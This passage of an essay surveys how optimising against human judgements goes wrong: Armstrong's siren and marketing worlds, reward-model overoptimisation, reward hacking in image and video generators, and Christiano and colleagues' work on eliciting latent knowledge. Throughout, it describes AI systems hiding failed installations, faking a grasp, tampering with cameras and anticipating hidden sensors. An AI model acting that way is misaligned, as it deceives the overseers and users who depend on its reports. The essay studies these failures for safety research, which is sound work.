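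The argument holds even without the evil AI. If a siren world is possible, an exhaustive search of possible worlds will reach it, and it will fool the inspectors as well as if someone had designed it.

There may be few siren worlds, since each needs both the suffering and the means to hide it, and making people happy is probably easier than faking their happiness. Armstrong accepts this but thinks a search would run into a more ordinary kind of bad world, which he calls a marketing world. The search picks it because it looks good, and it may be terrible in other ways even though nobody designed it to hide anything.

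He imagines two superintelligences. One looks after happy, independent people, and the other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. If an outside observer rates both worlds on a scale that both AIs know, the puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy. In a good town square, someone might be reading alone or arguing about football. A search for the happiest-looking square would instead pick one where everybody smiles all day.

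More checks don't remove the problem if the search takes them into account. If the city adds a written summary and an automated test, the search will favour designs that have appealing summaries, pass the test and look good to the residents.

### How much searching is too much?

Armstrong uses made-up figures to show how the size of the search matters. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is misleading (a siren or marketing world). The system draws N worlds at random and picks the one that looks best. If a fraction p of all worlds are misleading, it will draw Np misleading ones on average, and the chance of drawing at least one is about 1 − e^(−Np).

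| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Misleading worlds expected | Chance of at least one misleading world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | Practically zero |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | 63% |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Practically certain |

Even in the largest search, acceptable worlds outnumber misleading ones by 10²⁰ to one, but the system picks the top-ranked world, and that world is misleading.

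This calculation assumes that every misleading world looks better than every acceptable one. That is plausible for worlds that a search has selected because they look good, but some of the 10³⁰ acceptable worlds would look extremely good too.

It also assumes that misleading worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones. One of Armstrong's commenters doubts this because a world run by an AI with almost the right goals might look like a marketing world, and such AIs may be easier to build by accident than AIs with exactly the right goals. If one world in 10⁹⁰ were misleading, any search large enough to find an acceptable world would almost certainly find misleading ones too.

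The assumption of random draws matters most in practice, because a system can search 10¹¹⁰ worlds without inspecting each one. A design with 366 independent yes-or-no features has more than 10¹¹⁰ versions, and one with 432 has more than 10¹³⁰. If each feature affects the design's appearance separately, a system can find the best-looking version in a few hundred steps by improving one feature at a time. Limiting how many designs the system may look at would then give little protection.

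### Does the best-looking world have to be a bad one?

Several commenters objected that narrowing the search doesn't necessarily raise the share of good worlds in it. If the city divides all possible designs into random piles, each pile will contain the same share of good designs on average. Armstrong replied that what matters is whether the search includes any misleading world at all, not the share of good ones.

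A smaller example shows why he is right. Suppose 1,000 designs include 100 good ones and one misleading one that looks better than all the others. A system that searches all 1,000 always picks the misleading design. If it searches a random 100, it picks the misleading design only one time in ten, even though the proportions of good and misleading designs are the same on average.

A better objection is that the argument doesn't show that the best-looking world is worse than an average one. The best-looking design may not be the best, but if looks are the city's best evidence of quality, it still seems the safest choice. Armstrong answers that effort spent on one thing is usually taken from another, so a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples.

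Whether this answer works depends on how looks and hidden qualities are related. Suppose the city has £100,000 to divide between things that show in pictures and things that don't, such as drains. Let v and h be the amounts in thousands of pounds, and let the quality of the square be

Q = √v + √h

Each extra pound therefore adds less than the one before. An even split gives a quality of 14.1. Spending everything on looks gives 10, and no split gives less. If the city chose at random among all the splits that put at least half the money into looks, the average quality would be 13.3. In this case, the best-looking square is worse than the average result of choosing at random among squares that look reasonably good.

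The result would change if good drains also kept the paving clean, because a search for the best-looking city would then favour good drains. One commenter makes a similar point, that a world chosen for one good feature will often have others that tend to accompany it. But a city's budget is always limited, and a search for looks will first cut spending that doesn't show in the pictures.

### Rising scores and falling quality

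Researchers have measured what happens when a system pushes a learned score too far, though the most careful early measurements come from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, because enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The large model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised the language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

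At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score kept rising and the true score fell. When the system generated n answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the true score R followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best of 148 answers has a true score of 1, the highest this curve reaches, and the best of 60,000 has only 0.66. The researchers chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

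Gao and colleagues also show that simple random error can't explain the fall. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, each extra point of learned score would still add half a point of true score on average. Armstrong's critics have this situation in mind, where the top-scoring option is disappointing but still the best bet. In the experiments the true score fell, so the reward models must have made more harmful errors than this.

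### What image and video generators learned to do

The same pattern appears in more recent work on images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to maximise HPS, a score that predicts which images people prefer. The HPS score rose, as did a separate beauty score, but the images did worse on automated checks of whether they contained the right objects and matched their prompts. The images became too colourful, and some showed duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

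The preference score did little to steer the generator away from these faults. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one undistorted image and one that a person had marked as distorted. HPS gave the undistorted image the higher score in 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance.

Training the generator to pursue the learned preference introduced faults that the preference score didn't reflect, but it also made the generator better on average. On a separate benchmark of prompts, its overall score rose from 0.278 to 0.359 after training, and it improved on realism and consistency as well as beauty.

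When the outcomes are videos, optimising for a high score can also reduce motion. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, tuned a video generator against a fixed reward model that had learned from people's preferences between real videos. After 1,000 updates, the learned reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but on a standard set of automated measures, the amount of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality from 67.91 to 64.23. The subjects looked slightly more consistent from frame to frame, which is easier to achieve when they move less. *NoisEasier* (2026) likewise reports that rewards based on how well pictures match a prompt often push video generators towards static scenes.

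*CoRe* gives two conflicting sets of results for the halfway point of training, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. Its reward model also scored unfinished videos in the generator's internal format, which viewers don't see. This saves computing time but makes the reward easier to exploit than one based on finished videos.

Other generators develop biases that would matter in a public consultation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes one that began adding people the prompts hadn't mentioned and drifted towards an anime style. A second preference score, which the system wasn't optimising, rose at first and then stalled or fell. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) finds that reward models overvalue bright light, strong contrast and sharp detail, and that an image can score highly while getting the details of its prompt wrong. A generator with these biases would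 add a crowd and a blue sky to every drawing of the square.

Most of these faults, such as a bear with a human body, are easy for people to see. The reward model scored the images highly even though its human teachers could tell they were wrong. The images show that strong optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence for marketing worlds, which have to look good to the people themselves.

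The closest evidence for that comes from a study of faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that an AI had generated them all, though half were real photographs. Even among the real ones, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found attractive. The effect was smaller, but didn't disappear, when people were told to rank by image quality instead of personal taste.

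In four of the five preference models the researchers tested, the same bias was the strongest of those they looked for. They then gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the score from one of these models. The faces' average attractiveness, as rated by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The adjusted images had higher preference scores but no longer showed what the user had asked for.

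Here the reward model had correctly learned that people prefer attractive faces, so more accurate training on the same judgements wouldn't help. If a city's system learned this preference from drawings of squares, it would favour designs whose drawings were full of good-looking young people. If the drawings had to be accurate, it would have to design a square that really would be full of them, and one way to do that is to build a square that older and poorer residents avoid.

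Optimising for what most people find attractive can also leave out what some people value. *Position* (2025), a paper on artistic expression, reports that reward models score historically important artworks far below AI-generated images, and that image generators override requests for unconventional pictures.

### Stopping at good enough

Armstrong proposes that the system search less, either by choosing at random among worlds that pass a reasonable standard or by taking the first one that passes. With his figures, even a system that searched forever would then have only about one chance in 10²⁰ of choosing a misleading world. The remedy fails if whoever supplies the worlds wants to mislead. An evil AI, for example, could present only siren worlds. The remedy also becomes less effective as the standard rises, because when hardly any honest worlds can pass, most of those that do are misleading.

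A limit on the number of worlds is harder to set. Armstrong thinks that a search of 1,000 random worlds would probably be safe but would find nothing worth having, and that finding good ones might take at least a trillion. More practically, he suggests searching only realistic worlds. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.5 million. With so few, a misleading world is unlikely, and the decisions are important enough that some combinations should turn out well. But the decisions must not include whether to switch on an AI that itself searches for worlds that look good.

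One commenter was horrified by the idea of deliberately pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. The complaint is fair if this is meant as a permanent solution, since the goal stays wrong. It is a less convincing reason to keep searching, because a city that knows its measure is imperfect still has to decide how far to trust it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical version of both the danger and the remedy. They consider a system that pursues a fixed score for outcomes, learned from a limited amount of information about what people want. Under their assumptions, a highly capable system can be safe only if

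bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system could bring that outcome about if it tried. D is larger the further a system with an arbitrary goal would fall below the safety standard. If safety requires an average value of 0.5 and an arbitrary goal produces about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits, which would take at least 2.3 million choices between two pictures.

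The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models work only because this is false. For example, someone who dislikes one flooded square will probably dislike another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of bits needed could still be enormous. The extension still assumes that one group's value gives no information about another's, so we can't use it to estimate how much information a real system would need.

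They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Unless the choices available at the start are all equally good, some score and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than the starting point, however little information the designers provide. This supports Armstrong's idea, but the proof doesn't give a way to find the right amount.

For text models, researchers have begun to estimate it. One common limit is a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the limit should depend on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move, the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

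√min(ln M, K)

Once K is larger than ln M, extra optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so the model can move about twice as far before reaching this limit, and the best possible gain rises by about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but these again used a large reward model in place of people. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for residents choosing between pictures.

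*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early prevents a collapse without removing its cause. Staying close to the original generator can rule out good images that the generator would never have produced, so a city that wants an unusual square might never see one. *GARDO* (2025) treats this drawback as something to balance against the risk of exploitation.

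The alternative is to keep correcting the reward model while the system learns. Su and colleagues did this by repeatedly retraining theirs on the generator's latest videos and on good and bad examples of real videos. The amount of motion rose to 86.72, well above its starting level, but image quality ended at 64.40, lower than before any tuning. Hong and colleagues added a second score that detects distortions. They built it from about 200 example images, and it was right on 80% of the test pairs. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the effect of attractiveness from the preference scores, which in one case cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09.

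These corrections deal with faults that somebody has already noticed. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they find it, but argue that a complex world has too many possible failures to list in advance. A city could ask a separate group of residents to judge the designs, keep their answers out of the training data, and stop the search when their approval starts to fall. This would catch the human-bodied bear but not bad drains, because the second group would see the same attractive pictures as the first.

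### Accurate pictures in a flattering selection

A system can also make a design look better by choosing which accurate pictures of it to show. Suppose residents would score pictures of square A from 24 viewpoints at 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 24 will score about 0.69. Square B is better, with an average of 0.6, but it looks much the same from every viewpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its best picture will score about 0.64. A system that shows the most flattering picture of each square will therefore get more votes for A.

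This kind of selection rewards a square with one lovely corner, so a system that designs squares can score better by spending the budget on that corner.

The order in which people compare the options can also decide the result. Suppose residents fall into three equal groups. From best to worst, the first group ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the city holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner, even though everybody sees accurate pictures and votes sincerely. The city can avoid this by asking about all three pairs, which would show that there is no overall favourite.

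Narration directs attention in a similar way. A guide on a virtual tour could talk about the new market while the camera passes the boarded-up library, and every word could be true. In Armstrong's thought experiment, the siren world works partly through order and attention, since the inspector's first doubts make the later reassurance more convincing. But most actual experiments on AI persuasion use written messages or conversations, so they don't show how much a well-chosen camera path or a sympathetic voice would sway people.

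Hibbard's tours give some protection, because viewers can ask to see details such as the drains. But an AI with an accurate model of its viewers could predict their requests, and favour futures whose faults are in the parts they won't ask to see.

A city could use the same viewpoints for every design, as the researchers did with their virtual flights over the Norfolk coast. It should choose them at random and only after the designs are final. A system that knew the viewpoints in advance could design a square that looks lovely from those 24 places and neglect everything that can't be seen from them.

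## Could the picture itself be false?

Choosing viewpoints at random won't help a city if the system can control what the cameras see. In 2017, researchers used human preferences to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned instead to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as an early case of people misreading what a robot was doing.

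From that angle, a false grasp looked as good as a real one, so training rewarded both. The hand could therefore learn to fake a grasp without any plan to deceive.

In sensor tampering, a system changes what cameras or other instruments report without improving what they are meant to measure. For example, a system that manages a town square might replay footage of a busy market after the traders have left. Ordinary prediction errors shrink as the system gets better at prediction, but tampering becomes easier to plan.

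### Rewarding what people think happened

Lang and colleagues developed a theory of feedback from people who see only part of what a system does. They assume that a person uses the available evidence to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. Because her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these expected values, a standard reward model learns how good each trajectory looks to her.

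Let G be the true value of a trajectory and G_obs the value it appears to have. People can make two kinds of error:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is how much the people judging overestimate the trajectory, and E⁻ is how much they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does, then define two failures by comparing these averages for the policy that looks best and one that really is best.

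- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the truly best one, and people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate the policy less, but it really does worse. The system pays a price to make a good impression. A doctoral student does the same if she spends a whole meeting proving to her supervisor how hard she worked last week, and leaves no time to plan the next one.

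They prove that if each situation always produces the same evidence, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. Write J for a policy's average true value and J_obs for its average apparent value, and let E⁺ and E⁻ now stand for the average errors. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best one but a lower J. So its E⁺ must be higher, or its E⁻ must be lower, or both.

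In the paper's simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log of the results. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 to that value if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide any error message, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1.

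Suppose the second installation works half the time. If the assistant reports errors, the result is worth 11 or −4, for an average of 3.5. If it hides them, the result is worth 11 or −5, for an average of 3, so the user is better off when it reports errors.

But a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the driver. If the user thinks the two explanations are equally likely, she values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, so training favours this behaviour, which is called deceptive inflation.

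With these values, hiding errors stops looking better than reporting them once the user is suspicious enough to think there is more than a five in six chance that a log like this conceals a failure. But her suspicion can cause the other problem. The table compares the first case with one where the installation works only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure.

| What the assistant does | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
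|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second package and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious user would assume it was hiding a failure, so training favours an installation that will probably fail in plain view, a problem called overjustification. Similarly, if residents assume that any corner of a town square they can't see is neglected, a system might cut down the trees to give the camera a clear view.

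One remedy is to tell the learning program what people believe when they see each piece of evidence. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated person whose beliefs the program knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three tests, although they attributed one of these successes to luck, while the usual method never found it.

The corrected method failed in the first case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The user's choices therefore can't show how much she values each of these two outcomes separately. This is the same problem as the two identical squares, and knowing her beliefs perfectly doesn't solve it. With real people, researchers would also have to find out those beliefs, which differ from person to person.

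Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people ask the system about what they can't see. This only helps if the answers are true.

### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss how to get true answers from an AI. They imagine one that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its world model, which they call the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. A planner then chooses actions using a reward model trained on people's judgements of the predicted videos.

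Some plans are simple enough for people to follow, but others are too complicated, so people have to judge them by the predicted video. One complicated plan might keep a thief out. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video for each plan shows a diamond on its pedestal, which gives the planner no reason to prefer the plan that protects the real one. The predictions are also correct, because the camera really would show a diamond.

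To predict this video after a theft, the predictor must account for the fake or the altered camera somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information, which the model uses but does not output, "latent knowledge". They want to add a "reporter", a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered truthfully, people could reject a plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

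Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers. Suppose someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one at 7:05. It would plainly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, even though philosophers can argue about when a repaired chair stops being the same chair. Similarly, a reporter should distinguish a happy person on camera from an actor or a moving picture of that person. They don't require the reporter to explain technology that people have no concepts for.

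### Two reporters with the same answers

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI could run the vault, so that people could follow everything it did and spot its clumsy attempts at tampering. The reporter would learn from their answers and might then answer harder questions truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first, but at least two very different reporters would fit the same answers. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the world into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

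| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that people notice | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, because people can't correctly label the fourth. The data therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, and mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people get 20 of 10,000 labels wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,980.

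Better labels would reduce this disadvantage, though even perfect labels would only produce a tie. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are sure are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how people might be mistaken.

Training might break the tie in favour of the human simulator because translation can be difficult. A person thinks of the diamond as one object with a location, but the predictor might store what is at each point in space, or use concepts no human would recognise. As the predictor becomes larger and stranger, translation can become more complicated, while imitating a person stays about as hard.

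Christiano and colleagues reject any training method as soon as someone can describe a coherent case where it would fail, however unlikely. They use this test because they fear that methods that work on today's AI could fail quickly once AI outsmarts people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### More cameras

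A second camera at the side would have exposed the false grasp, so adding sensors is a sensible first response. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they don't want to rely on it. Each new sensor, like each extra check on a design, gives the search one more thing to satisfy, and people end up in an arms race with their own AI.

The city could keep some sensors out of the system's training. For example, the people who label the videos would see readings from a hidden microphone, but the predictor would only learn to predict what the main camera records. In a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, objects that the reporter might infer the existence of other sensors, predict their readings, and output what a person who had seen all of them would believe. The planner would then again have a reason to fool every sensor.

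A commenter defends the idea by arguing that engineers control the training data. If all the data dates from before the new sensors, the planner is unlikely to learn actions aimed at them. The commenter also suggests teaching a reporter to rely on the extra sensor, then giving the reporter uneventful readings while the planner learns. The planner would then gain nothing by fooling the extra sensor.

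This defence is reasonable for a system that knows little about the world. But a system that has learned how security works could expect hidden microphones even without data about these particular ones. The dull readings also mean the sensor can't catch tampering while the planner is learning. The sensor would be more useful afterwards, as an independent check on what the system does.

Several hidden sensors give much better protection than one, but only if they fail independently. If each has a 30% chance of revealing a piece of tampering, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent sensors will reveal it. If any trick that defeats one sensor also defeats the other four, the chance stays at 30%.

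Another suggestion is to train the predictor on many randomly placed sensors and then ask it what an imaginary one would show. The predictor has learned only about real sensors, so it might give nonsense for one that doesn't exist. The commenter replies that nonsense would at least be easy to spot. A harder problem is that an AI that finds and alters every real sensor would have altered the imaginary one too, had it been real, so the correct prediction is the altered reading.

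People could also investigate afterwards, for example by building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. This fails if the AI controls the instruments that record the result. If another AI designs the experiment, running it could involve tampering and so create evidence of tampering where there had been none.

Trusting only evidence that a short experiment can produce could make the most thorough tampering look the safest. The rule is meant to avoid false alarms, since tampering from scratch should take longer than a short experiment. But in an invented example from the Alignment Research Center, tampering takes 10N + 100 steps and uncovering it takes N. Tampering from scratch can then take little more than 100 steps, so experiments would have to be limited to 100. That limit would catch tampering that took 200 steps, which takes 10 to uncover, but miss tampering that took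 2,100, which takes 200 to uncover.

### Making the model reveal what it knows

Instead of adding more sensors, developers could train the reporter better. In one proposal, a human operator tries to fool a second person who is watching the video. The operator knows what happened and supplies the labels, so a reporter that copies the watcher's beliefs gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could do well by simulating a much more careful watcher, who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands.

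AI assistants could help people to understand more, but learning to predict something may be much easier than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of predicting how a protein folds, which may take far less computing than explaining why it folds that way. Bringing human understanding up to the predictor's level could therefore take far more resources than training the predictor.

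Other proposals leave the data alone and favour reporters with particular features.

| Feature to favour | Why it might lead to the truth | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A translator doesn't need a full model of human reasoning | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows |
| Speed | The predictor has already worked out what happened | People's answers to the training questions may be quick to imitate |
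| Using early steps in the predictor's calculations | The predictor may work out that there was a theft before it works out the final video | It may be clear early on that people won't notice a theft, before it is clear whether there will be one |
| Consistency across similar cases | Imitated answers change suddenly when tampering becomes visible | The reporter may find a false account that stays consistent |

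Christiano and colleagues saw the most promise in combining some of these, because a reporter that has to keep many false answers consistent might need more computation than one that translates, but they could not show that it always would. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. Thirty-two won between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Each prize-winning proposal dealt with every counterexample published by then. The organisation then described a new counterexample to each main type of winning proposal, so the contest produced no method that met its standard.

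One winning idea is that small changes in the world shouldn't completely change the truth. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. The tenth attempt takes about 0.002 seconds and happens between two frames, so nobody can see it. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but a human simulator would suddenly change its answer from "stolen" to "safe", a jump that training could penalise.

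This would work if similar events always produced similar calculations inside the predictor. But the predictor might store its information as something like sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. A truthful reporter's answers would then also change abruptly.

Another type of proposal rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI work out what the predictor has calculated. True answers should help more than answers that match what a naive person would believe. But the reporter could also pass on information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that nobody can check. The stronger proposals restricted both, but the Alignment Research Center thought the unchecked answers might still give the reporter enough freedom to do this.

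A third type trains a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor is simple, so truthful reporting should be easy, and each later reporter needs only a small update. Many machine learning researchers hope that honesty will carry over from each reporter to the next. It might not if a predictor develops a completely new way of predicting, because imitating people could then be the easiest way to report on the new part.

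The organisation judged these ideas by argument, without testing them on trained models. An imperfect reporter could still be useful, but how useful depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose 1,000 plans look excellent and 100 of them involve tampering. The reporter catches 90 of those and rejects no honest plans. If the planner picks at random from the 910 that pass, the chance of tampering falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But if tampering makes a video look slightly better than an honest plan can, a planner that picks the best-looking video will choose one of the ten tampered plans that the reporter missed.

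### Letting tomorrow's people decide

A truthful reporter could say whether the people in a predicted video are real and unharmed, but not whether a society a century from now would be good. Christiano and colleagues suggest that nobody alive today needs to decide this.

Instead, a person uses the reporter to compare the versions of herself that could exist in 24 hours, depending on what the AI does. She picks the version she would most trust to make the next decision. If one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, she will probably pick the first. She can also pick someone else she considers wiser. The AI then predicts whom that person would pick next, and so on. After many steps, it chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

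This differs from Hibbard's tours, where today's people score a distant future directly. Here, each person judges only the next small change, much as people decide what to do tomorrow and leave later decisions to their future selves. This also avoids some of the shock Karnofsky describes, because each judge is used to nearly everything she sees.

The AI doesn't need to predict the last person's opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect it could mostly keep people safe and preserve their options until they work out what they want. They assume this is fairly easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans. The scheme also needs the reporter to work at every step, because otherwise the AI could win approval with a false video of a healthy person.

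Small mistakes could add up over so many steps. Suppose each daily choice has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error that nobody later corrects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 31% after ten years and 84% after fifty. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process could go wrong, but point out that people take the same risk without AI. This is a fair point, but an AI that acts on the results could make a mistake much harder to reverse.

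Manipulation is a more serious weakness, because it can leave someone looking well. In the report's example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later she decides to devote her life to making them. Nothing that happens to her in between looks wrong, so comparing one day with the next won't reveal the manipulation. The reporter wouldn't be expected to detect it either, because she has no way to understand how the advertisement worked.

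Christiano and colleagues would therefore compare many futures that look equally good to her today. If she could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and only one would have led her to love paperclips, the AI should give that conclusion little weight. The AI can do this without knowing how the advertisement changed her mind, but it has to predict what would have happened in the other 999 cases. Christiano and colleagues admit that this may be very difficult when another intelligent system is working against the AI.

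Unusual conclusions aren't always wrong, either. Suppose most mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, and only the normal one keeps them sane. Averaging over all the mixtures would then favour the mad conclusions. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI should give more weight to conditions like the ones humans are adapted to. That solves the air example, but it doesn't help with a good influence that is rare. If only one of 1,000 books would persuade a resident that she had been unfair to the market traders, the AI would dismiss her change of mind just as it dismissed the paperclips.
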